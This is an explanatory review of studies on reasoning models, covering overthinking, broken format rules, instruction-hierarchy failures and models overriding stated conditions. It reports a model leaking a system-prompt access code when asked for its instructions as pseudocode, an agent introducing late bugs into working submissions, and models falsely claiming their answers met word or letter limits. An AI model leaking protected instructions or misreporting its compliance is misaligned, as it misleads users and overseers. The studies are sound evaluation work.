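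Caldarella and colleagues tested five models that reason about images on six sets of questions about diagrams, charts and geometry. They also tested Qwen3 and InternS1 on text alone, using the 2025 AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All seven are open models from 2025. The method needs the full trace and a way to restart the model partway through it, which are hard to get for commercial models.

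The table gives a selection of their results, in percent. "At once" means that the model had to answer without reasoning.

| Model and test | Accuracy at once | Accuracy at default length | Accuracy at first correct prefix | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 7.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL, VMCBench | 75.7 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 9.2 |
| VL-Rethinker, MathVista | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.9 | 11.9 |
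| R1-VL, MMStar | 54.5 | 58.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Across the five image models, *H* ranged from 3.9% to 7.8% on AI2D (science diagrams) and from 6.6% to 14.2% on MathVista (visual mathematics). It was higher on harder mathematics, reaching 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems a year.

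Caldarella and colleagues emphasize how much accuracy the models would gain by stopping at the first correct prefix, nearly 10 points on average for the image models. Apart from rounding, this gain equals *H*, because only harmful runs change from wrong to right under ideal stopping. It therefore isn't separate evidence from *H*.

Users also can't apply ideal stopping in practice, because finding the first correct prefix requires knowing the answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that doesn't require the answer, which stops the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. The traces got shorter, but *H* did not fall.

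Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared each of 4,842 harmful traces from the image models with its last correct prefix and attributed the change to misreading the image, miscalculating or faulty logic. Miscalculation was never the most common cause for any model on any test. Misreading accounted for as much as 73.8% of one model's harmful traces on MathVision, and faulty logic for 70.9% of another's on MathVerse. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

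The sorting case would presumably count as faulty logic, which includes changing an answer without new evidence. But Qwen3.6-35B had to assign one of the three causes even when the trace was ambiguous, and it had no option for an early answer that was right by luck.

### Could the early answers be guesses?

Forcing an answer at every prefix gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Suppose a model guesses independently at random among four options at each of ten prefixes, the last of which gives its final answer. The chance that all ten guesses are wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so 94% of its runs would contain at least one correct answer. Only 25% would end with one, and the other 69% would count as harmful overthinking even though the model was only guessing.

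Caldarella and colleagues reply that the rate of apparent harm was .24 on questions with free-form answers and .11 on multiple-choice questions. They argue that guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because a guess often succeeds on multiple-choice questions.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against blind guessing as the main explanation. The comparison pools questions from different tests instead of asking the same questions in both formats, so the free-form ones may have been harder. In the text-only experiments, it is essentially between AIME and GPQA, two very different exams. *H* can't exceed the share of final answers that are wrong, so it can be higher on a harder test. Harder questions also tend to produce longer traces, which have more prefixes that could be right by chance.

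The AIME and GPQA results can be checked against chance separately. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372.5 steps, and one independent blind guess per step would include the right number about 31% of the time. About 80% of its wrong runs contained a correct prefix (33.3 of 41.7 points). Blind guessing is unlikely to produce that rate, but the model may have been switching between a few plausible numbers.

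On GPQA, luck is a much better explanation. Half of Qwen3's wrong runs contained a correct prefix, which is about the rate expected from a model that switched answers once or twice while guessing. A model that tries one of the other three options at random before settling on a wrong one will have passed through the right answer a third of the time, and a model that tries two will have done so two-thirds of the time.

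*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked forced answers through traces and found that, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and soon changed back about three times per trace. A correct answer at a single prefix could be one of these brief changes. A stricter count might require the right answer to persist over several prefixes, or require the model to have written it unprompted.

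Caldarella and colleagues checked that their results were repeatable by rerunning VL-Rethinker on MathVision with different random seeds, another forcing sentence and another program for extracting the answers. The estimated position of the first correct prefix stayed similar, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the procedure. The correct answers could still be guesses, since a model that favors a certain guess may well make it again.

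The rate also depends on how often researchers check the model's answer, because extra checks can add correct prefixes but never remove them. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 367 competition mathematics problems. Of the 2,936 runs, 100 (3.4%) had a correct answer at an early checkpoint but ended with a wrong one. The rate stayed between 1% and 4% when the researchers varied the randomness of the sampling and the definition of a final answer. The losses were concentrated in some of the problems. The much higher AIME rates come from other models and harder problems, so the method doesn't explain the whole difference, and neither figure is a general rate of harmful overthinking.

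### Repairs as well as losses

Counting only lost answers leaves out the wrong answers that a model corrects by reasoning longer. In eight of the nine rows of the table, the default length beat answering immediately. The gain was 27 to 33 points for the two text models on AIME and for InternS1 on GPQA, and 19 points for Qwen3 on GPQA. In the remaining row, ThinkLite-VL lost 0.6 points on VMCBench. Many of the runs counted as harmful may also have needed some reasoning to reach the right answer before losing it.

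In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right without forcing the models to answer. They used a language model to find each candidate answer that a reasoning model wrote in its trace, then compared each candidate with the next. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of later candidates were right when the previous one was right and wrong when it was wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. Final answers were still 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, so the models corrected more answers than they spoiled, but the reasoning after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of their tokens.

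The balance was similar in *REIN* (2026), which trained a model to reflect on a draft answer before delivering it. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct ones wrong (0.9%), a net gain of 60 correct answers.

At the same rates, reflection would do net harm on a very easy task. If 990 of 1,000 first drafts were right, it would spoil about 9 of them and repair only 1 of the 10 wrong ones. It breaks even when about 92% of first drafts are right. The rates would probably differ on easy tasks, since a model may be less likely to abandon a right answer to an easy question. But even if they stayed the same, rechecking could help on difficult mathematics and hurt on an obvious ordering, because more of the drafts on the easier task are already right.

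The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on tests that reward step-by-step computation. But on LogiQA2, a logic test that the researchers describe as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate overall.

### Ordinary errors and stopping too soon

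If no prefix gives the right answer, the model has made an ordinary error. On GPQA, 22.1% of Qwen3's runs were ordinary errors, and another 22.1% ended in harmful overthinking. A reader could not tell these two groups apart from the final answers alone, or from the length of the traces alone.

A model can also drop a good approach before finishing it, which researchers call underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found this in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics. The models often switched approaches, signaling the change with words such as "alternatively". They switched more often in their wrong responses, which were also longer. A long trace can therefore contain too little work on each idea.

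The same kind of language appears when models lose right answers. *Know When to Stop* (Zhou et al., 2026) studied cases in which extended reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of them, the model openly reconsidered before it abandoned its approach. So a word like "alternatively" doesn't show which failure is under way, because that depends on whether the approach had already produced the right answer.

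A test that penalizes only overthinking would favor models that barely reason. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore combines performance on easy questions, adjusted for unnecessary thinking, with accuracy on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no thinking mode, scored 92.8% on the easy questions and 8.8% on the hard ones, for a combined score of 16.1 out of 100.

Some runs would meet the definition of harmful overthinking even though the extra reasoning probably didn't cause the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a training run in which the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, the right answer, and then answered 48. The model had been rewarded for answering 48 because the answer key used in training was wrong. If it had been forced to answer partway through its reasoning, it might have said 24. But when Anthropic analyzed the model's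 internal activity, it traced the "48" back to the problem statement, before any reasoning had begun, which suggests that the model had memorized the answer.

### An agent that worked past a working solution

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced, also sometimes did harm by continuing after it had succeeded. Anthropic tested the model as an agent on software and AI research tasks. In some runs it had a working solution, kept changing it, and introduced late bugs that ended up in the submission. A working program is much better evidence of an earlier success than an answer the model was forced to give early, which may be a guess.

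Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or on which tasks. It found the behavior with a new Claude-based analysis tool that compared the runs of different models. Continuing past a working solution was not always a mistake, since several tasks asked for code that was as fast as possible, and a first working version would have scored poorly. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result, so it believes that problems of this kind did not affect its overall assessment. Reporting the best result also means that the published scores would not show a late bug in any other run.

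## Instructions that get lost: length, format and wording rules

Many prompts contain small rules alongside the main request, such as staying under 100 words, using no commas or returning only the list. Models still break these rules, even though they are easy to understand and a program can usually check whether an answer obeys them. The reason is rarely clear from the answer alone, because a model can write too much whether it never noticed the word limit or planned its answer around it.

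### Three places where a rule can fail

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, classify these failures by the first step that goes wrong. They study prompts in which two instructions conflict and one has priority. For example, a system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks anything in a retrieved document. They compare each failed answer with the reasoning trace before it.

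In an identification failure, the trace leaves out the rule or misstates it. Suppose someone starts a chat by asking for replies without bullet points. Eight exchanges later, the model plans its next reply in detail without mentioning the request, then uses bullet points.

In a conflict-resolution failure, the trace contains the relevant instructions, but the model gives priority to the wrong one. A shop might tell its chatbot to keep every answer under 50 words. When a customer asks for a full explanation of the returns policy, the model includes both instructions in its trace but follows the customer's and writes a 300-word reply.

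In a realization failure, the model reaches the right decision in its trace but doesn't carry it out in its answer. It might plan to return only a list and then open with "Here is your list". Kariyappa and Suh describe a more serious case, in which the system prompt defined a secret access code and banned it from the response. When the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, the model noted the ban in its trace but still included the access code in the pseudocode.

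The researchers tested three models from 2026: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of 541 prompts, two instructions conflicted on things like capital letters, quotation marks and word counts, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between them. A program checked each answer, and a language model that knew which instruction had priority diagnosed the failures from the traces.

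The models generally broke more rules as the number of extra exchanges grew. With no extra exchanges, Qwen3.6 mostly gave the wrong instruction priority, but as exchanges were added, it increasingly missed the earlier rule. Gemma shifted the same way but failed less often. On a separate set of safety prompts, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were realization failures.

A model may still have access to a rule that drops out of its trace. In another experiment, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the last message asked for French. Gemma's compliance fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly, at every length.

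DeepSeek-r1's number-word errors don't fit this scheme neatly, because the prompt contained no competing instruction to sort by value. Kariyappa and Suh ran their models only with reasoning, so their results can't show whether the models would have followed more of the rules without it.

### Asking ordinary models to reason first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with more than 20 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable constraints. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with constraints that can depend on one another, so failing one may automatically fail the next. Its scoring relies partly on a language model.

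Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step about the constraints. Some of the individual model scores from an earlier preprint appear here as percentages.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning first | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
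| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

According to the preprint, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned first, but its table lists only 13 models, of which 12 did worse and Mixtral did better. The median change was a drop of 5.9 points. All the models did worse on ComplexBench, though often by less. Llama 3 8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval but only 0.9 on ComplexBench.

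These falls are surprising because the reasoning prompt included an explicit instruction to consider the constraints. The length of the reasoning correlated only weakly with the change in score for every model. Li and colleagues also found that the models' attention to the constraints was lower when they wrote an answer after reasoning.

To see what reasoning had changed, the researchers read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or putting the whole response in quotation marks. It also helped with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter "q" six times. One prompt asked for a cover letter ending in exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a period when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, its trace included a reminder that nothing could follow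 the number, and it left the period out.

The harm took two main forms. Sometimes the models planned the content but neglected a mechanical rule, so they went over a word limit or used capitals in a text that had to be all lowercase. In other cases they added something meant to help, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language, or a comment after a quotation that had to stand alone.

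The two examples Li and colleagues give of this harm are weaker than their general description of it. In one, the prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and told the model to repeat "the exact entire request above" first. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the request and wrote the ad. With reasoning, it mistakenly also copied the sentence that told it to repeat the request, and that sentence contains a comma. The ad itself had none. Both rules appeared in the reasoning trace, so the model hadn't forgotten the ban on commas.

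In the other example, Claude wrote a haiku in Italian that obeyed every rule, including a ban on commas. Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because the reasoning before the haiku contained commas, yet they didn't count the reasoning as breaking the Italian-only rule, even though it was in English. They say they scored only the answers, so this may be an isolated mistake. If they scored many other runs this way, some of the measured harm would come from violations in the reasoning rather than in the answers.

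### Models trained to reason

Most of the large drops occurred in ordinary models prompted to reason. Models trained to reason at length barely differed from their counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval in its normal mode and 90.2% in its thinking mode, a difference of about three constraints out of 834. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the gaps were 0.8 points for the Claude pair and 0.1 for the DeepSeek pair.

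The DeepSeek comparison isn't controlled, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. R1 went through more training than V3, and that training could have made it worse at following instructions even if the reasoning in each run did no harm. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension in current training methods between improving reasoning and preserving the ability to follow instructions.

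Comparisons between such pairs can be misleading, as a test of a different behavior shows. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) measures "warm restraint", a subjective quality of a model's replies. Separately trained reasoning models scored far below their chat counterparts. But in 11 models tested with reasoning both on and off, turning it on made none significantly worse and three significantly better.

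Training in long reasoning also does not fully explain which models keep following instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points on IFEval when prompted to reason, the same as in its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.9. A high starting score was not enough to prevent a drop either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B started slightly above DeepSeek-V3 but lost 7.0 and 8.3 points.

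Two small distilled versions of R1 lost 3.1 and 5.8 points when prompted to reason. These models write long traces even without the prompt, so their "direct" answers probably involved reasoning too. Their results therefore measure the effect of the added prompt more than the difference between reasoning and not reasoning.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models allow a cleaner comparison because users can turn their reasoning off. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the software inserts an empty block of reasoning before the answer, so the model replies directly. The model and the user's prompt stay the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models using this switch and on four of Tencent's Hunyuan models using a similar one.

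An answer passed only if it met every constraint in its prompt. The table shows scores, in percent, for seven of the nine models. The last two columns show the share of all prompts on which thinking turned a failure into a pass, and the share on which it turned a pass into a failure.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
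| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking on, while three of the four Hunyuan models did better. The net changes are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest drop, thinking hurt about 64 prompts and helped about 45. If thinking made no difference overall, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, according to a standard test for paired results.

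Although the averages are small, between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these changes might happen after any minor edit to a prompt, and Senthil Kumar doesn't report how many. But the changes followed a pattern. With thinking on, Qwen3 got better at rules that involve counting or organizing the whole response, such as a required number of words or highlighted sections. It got worse at rules about exact form, such as using no commas, writing entirely in lowercase, ending with a set phrase or repeating the prompt.

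Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results can't confirm the grouping. The Hunyuan results can confirm it because the groups were already fixed by then. With built-in reasoning, all four Hunyuan models improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points on the counting and organizing rules but got worse by 5.3 to 9.6 points on the exact-form rules. This is the best evidence so far that built-in reasoning makes models worse at following exact-form rules, even when their overall score rises.

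Much of the loss seems linked to longer answers. On average, thinking added between 11 and 67 words to the Qwen3 models' final answers, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma or capital letter. Across all the Qwen3 data, performance on the exact-form rules fell by 8.5 points, but it fell by between 1.6 and 2.3 points when Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length. This doesn't prove that length caused the rest of the drop, because the comparison leaves out the prompts where thinking changed the answer most.

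These results partly contradict what Li and colleagues found by reading cases. Both studies found that reasoning can make models worse at writing only in lowercase and avoiding commas. But Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps models put quotation marks around a response and hurts their ability to keep to word limits, while Senthil Kumar found that it makes them worse at using quotation marks and better at meeting required word counts. The studies used different models and elicited reasoning differently, and Li and colleagues don't give a success rate for each type of rule. Where the two disagree about a model's built-in reasoning, Senthil Kumar's figures are the better guide.

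Some failures that look like lost instructions are counting errors. In one run, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. Its trace planned 150 words for each, and its answer ended with "Word count: 300", but the answer had only 247 words. In another, Qwen3-4B had to write a scoring guide for a new employee with fewer than six uses of the letter "i". Its trace counted letters at length, wrongly found an "i" in "Teamwork", and settled on a total of five. The finished guide contained 69. Both models kept track of the rule but couldn't reliably check whether they had followed it, and both answers incorrectly stated that they had.

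A newer test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), compares models with thinking on and off on tasks that depend on individual letters. One task is to identify palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right with thinking off and 88.6% with it on, a difference of roughly 50 errors on 800 strings. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the tasks it had nearly mastered. The Qwen result shows that turning on reasoning can still hurt a 2026 model on a very simple task, though checking for a palindrome isn't the same as remembering a rule about format.

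Both models are small by current standards. No one seems to have published a similar IFEval comparison for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still trade exact form for better counting and organization.

### Rules about the reasoning itself

A user can also give instructions about the trace, such as asking a model to reason in French or without commas. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well six open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, follow such instructions. They used 300 questions from mathematics, science and common-sense benchmarks, each paired with one of six kinds of rule: a specified language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters only or no commas.

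On average, only 15.6% of the traces followed the instructions, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0%. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use, but no model produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. When Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, its trace began by restating the limit in a sentence that was already too long, though its final answer, 15, was correct.

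Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that about a fifth of ordinary traces would fall under it by chance. A model that ignored the instruction could therefore score around 20% on that rule.

For comparison, the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning in the visible response and applied the same rules there. Compliance rose to 57.3%, which shows that the models could follow the rules much better in text meant for the user. However, this test didn't measure how well they follow rules in their ordinary answers.

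A model can break a rule in its reasoning trace and still follow it in its answer. If someone asks for a poem without commas, the model can use commas while planning, provided the poem has none. The haiku that Li and colleagues marked as a failure is one such case. Rules about the trace matter to people who want to audit the reasoning, control its cost or keep private information out of it, but most users who set a format care only about the answer. Later work such as *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) therefore scores the trace and the final answer separately.

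Kwon and colleagues suggest that training causes the low scores, since developers reward correct answers and give little attention to the form of the trace. That fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, which did not depend on whether the trace followed a user's rules. Models also followed instructions less often on harder question sets, even after adjustment for trace length.

### Questions that need very little reasoning

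Some prompts never state the rule that a sensible person would follow. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Don't Reason", contains 150 prompts to which the best response is short. Some refer to documents that don't exist or ask for facts that nobody could know from the prompt. Others bury a simple question in irrelevant detail or contain a sum that can't work. The researchers gave 25 of the prompts to colleagues without guidance, and the colleagues answered 82% correctly on average.

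One prompt describes a recipe with 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, but the frosting uses 70 mL. An equal share would be 40 mL, so the expected response is to point out the contradiction. A 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 identified the contradiction early but then generated more than 29,000 tokens in attempts to reconcile the numbers.

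The main results count an answer only if the model finished within 1,000 tokens. Combining the five categories of prompt gives these overall scores:

| Model | Prompt alone | With instructions on handling such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 40% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 49% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1% | 3% |

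The token limit causes a large part of the reasoning models' shortfall on questions that people find easy, because a model that reasons for 1,500 tokens and then answers correctly gets no credit. With instructions and no limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4o on average. The table counts wasted reasoning and wrong answers together, so it can't show how often long reasoning made a model miss the point.

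The instructions sometimes made the models less accurate. Prompts in one category might describe a friend's work on black holes and then ask, "how's everything going on your end?" The model only had to answer that last question. GPT-4o got 84% of these right without instructions and 8% with them, and Claude fell from 80% to 4%. After being told how to handle unanswerable and missing questions, both models stopped responding to the friendly question at the end. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so long reasoning can't explain its drop.

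Bamgbose and colleagues also tested OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored 41% overall at high effort, 37% at medium and 39% at low. The smaller one scored 28%, 30% and 30%. At every level, both models were good at spotting references to nonexistent documents and poor at recognizing unanswerable questions.

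## Conditions that are understood and then set aside

The distilled version of R1 identified the contradiction in the milk recipe but carried on as if the recipe had to work. Similarly, models can correctly interpret a sound but unusual condition and then replace it with a more familiar one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this instruction overriding in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*.

Overriding is easy to confuse with forgetting, misreading and inability, because all of them can lead to the same wrong answer. A model that forgets a condition stops using it without rejecting it. A model that misreads the condition uses the wrong version throughout, and one that lacks the ability has the right condition but can't work out what follows from it. To show overriding, researchers need a trace in which the condition appears correctly before the model departs from it, and some reason to think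 the model could have solved the problem as written.

In some runs with number words, DeepSeek-r1 seems to override the prompt's instruction in favor of numeric order. No instruction in the prompt favored numeric order, so that rule presumably came from the model's training.

### The infertile rabbits

In a famous puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, and no rabbits die. Each month's total is the sum of the previous two, which gives the Fibonacci sequence: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 pairs in the twelfth month.

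Jang and colleagues changed the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". A model without long reasoning correctly answered that the population stays at one pair. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as "trivial", reinterpreted the condition as "temporarily infertile", and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

The model's trace discussed both the condition and how reading it literally made the puzzle trivial, so forgetting or misreading the condition doesn't explain the answer. Inability is also a poor explanation, because a constant population is easier to work out than a Fibonacci sequence. Newborn rabbits in the original puzzle are temporarily infertile, so replacing one word was enough to restore the familiar problem.

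In another example, the prompt stated that "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but the model took the sentence for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs. In a competition mathematics problem, the prompt specified that *z* was a positive real number, but the model assumed it was a complex number at a distance of 4 from zero.

### How ReasoningTrap works

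These examples illustrate ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems that Jang and colleagues built to measure overriding. It contains 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles.

For the mathematics, the researchers started with 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest problems in the MATH500 set. GPT-4o-mini proposed five variants of each, 1,100 in all. Another model, o4-mini, checked that each variant was consistent and solvable and had a different solution from the original, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the results. Only 34 AIME variants and 50 MATH500 variants passed. One of the original problems describes six races between two runners, Zou and Chou, and asks for the probability that Zou wins exactly five. A proposed variant has only one race, which Zou has already won, and asks for the probability that he wins exactly one.

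Most of the puzzles are famous ones with the difficulty removed. In one, the solver has to measure 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. In another, the solver is told that one of 12 coins is rumored to be heavier but that all the coins are identical, and then has to say which coin is heavier.

Each model attempted each problem 16 times in the main experiments. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so even models without a thinking mode could write out some reasoning. The comparison is therefore between shorter and longer reasoning rather than between reasoning and none.

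The main measure, p-pass@1, leaves out any run in which the model doesn't seem to have registered the condition:

p-pass@1 = runs that registered the condition and gave the right answer / all runs that registered the condition

To separate overriding a condition from misreading it, p-pass@1 counts only the runs in which the model recognizes the condition. If a model recognizes the condition in 80 of 100 runs and answers 40 of those 80 correctly, its p-pass@1 is 50%.

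A second measure, the contamination ratio, tracks how far a trace drifts toward the original problem. Jang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and used a text-embedding model to convert each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared it with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version:

Contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

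If 13 of the 20 paragraphs in a rabbit trace resemble the Fibonacci solution more than the infertile one, the ratio is 0.65. p-pass@1 changed little at ratios below about 0.4 but fell sharply above that. When reasoning models gave wrong answers, the ratio tended to rise through the trace. The models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

The ratio describes the drift better than it explains it, because once a model has decided to solve the Fibonacci puzzle, its later paragraphs will resemble the Fibonacci solution. A paragraph explaining why the Fibonacci sequence does not apply might also resemble that solution, since embeddings capture a text's topic as well as its conclusion.

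### Three ways to leave the condition behind

Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the contaminated traces. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps generating new readings of a clear question and may switch between them partway through. In "input distrust", it assumes that the prompt contains a typo, a mistranslation or some other error, as in the Tower of Hanoi example. In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones. This last pattern may not be overriding, because the model may never have taken in the conditions it fails to follow.

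A model can also keep a condition but invent a special case that satisfies it. In *SCoRE*, a test of everyday reasoning, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to match four photos to a leather jacket, a carnation, a birdcage and coriander. According to one clue, the item in photo 3 had a white flower, which pointed to coriander. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the birdcage instead, because someone might have decorated it with white flowers.

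Another clue ruled out a "flower or grass" for photo 3, and o1-preview had classed coriander as a grass or herb. It probably gave the odd explanation because it had already excluded the right answer and needed to make another item fit. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, solved the puzzle. The birdcage is an example of how long reasoning can go wrong, but it isn't evidence that it usually does, since o1-preview had the highest overall accuracy of the 13 models in the main test, at 69.8% against 44.8% for GPT-4o.

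### What happened on the puzzles

The table shows ReasoningTrap puzzle results in percent, with the result for the model that reasons at length to the right of each arrow. The first four rows compare the same model with thinking off and then on, and the other rows compare different models.

| Model or pair | Registered the condition | Accuracy over all runs | p-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 → 97.4 | 64.5 → 38.0 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
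| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 → 96.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 → 79.7 | 73.3 → 52.8 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 → 94.1 | 65.9 → 65.6 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 → 97.3 | 54.0 → 50.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73.0 → 97.7 | 30.2 → 38.4 | 40.9 → 39.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 89.1 → 39.8 | 58.6 → 29.5 | 63.6 → 56.4 |

The two Qwen3 models best fit the description of overriding. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B registered the condition more often but answered correctly much less often. Multiplying its p-pass@1 by its registration rate gives the share of all runs that registered the condition and were right. Subtracting that from the registration rate gives the share that registered it and were still wrong, which rose from about 22% with thinking off to about 60% with thinking on.

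Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 20.5 points, but its registration rate fell too. By the same calculation, about 9 points of the drop came from runs that registered the condition and about 11 from runs that did not, so by this measure more than half of the drop was not due to overriding. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, so turning on a thinking mode does not always cause the problem.

For the pairs of different models, p-pass@1 can be misleading. QwQ-32B answered more puzzles correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, yet its p-pass@1 was slightly lower. Qwen2.5-32B failed to register the condition in 27% of its runs, and p-pass@1 excludes those runs, nearly all of which were wrong. QwQ-32B registered almost every condition, so almost all its errors counted. The same effect turns a 3-point difference in accuracy between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 into a 14-point difference in p-pass@1. Accuracy over all runs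 would matter more to a user who wants a correct answer.

### Weak points in the test

The registration rates depend on GPT-4o-mini, which judged only the first 15 paragraphs of each output. It was told to look for any reasoning step similar to one in the reference solution. A match therefore shows that the right idea probably appeared early, but it doesn't show that the reasoning model accepted the idea or understood what it implied.

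The 15-paragraph limit may also favor models with short answers. A short answer may fit entirely within the limit, so if it solves the wrong problem throughout, the judge will probably find no match and the answer will be excluded from p-pass@1. A long trace can mention the right idea in its opening paragraphs, go wrong later, and still be included. For o4-mini, the 39.8% registration rate may be a poor measure of what the model registered, because OpenAI does not release full traces and the judge probably received much less of the reasoning.

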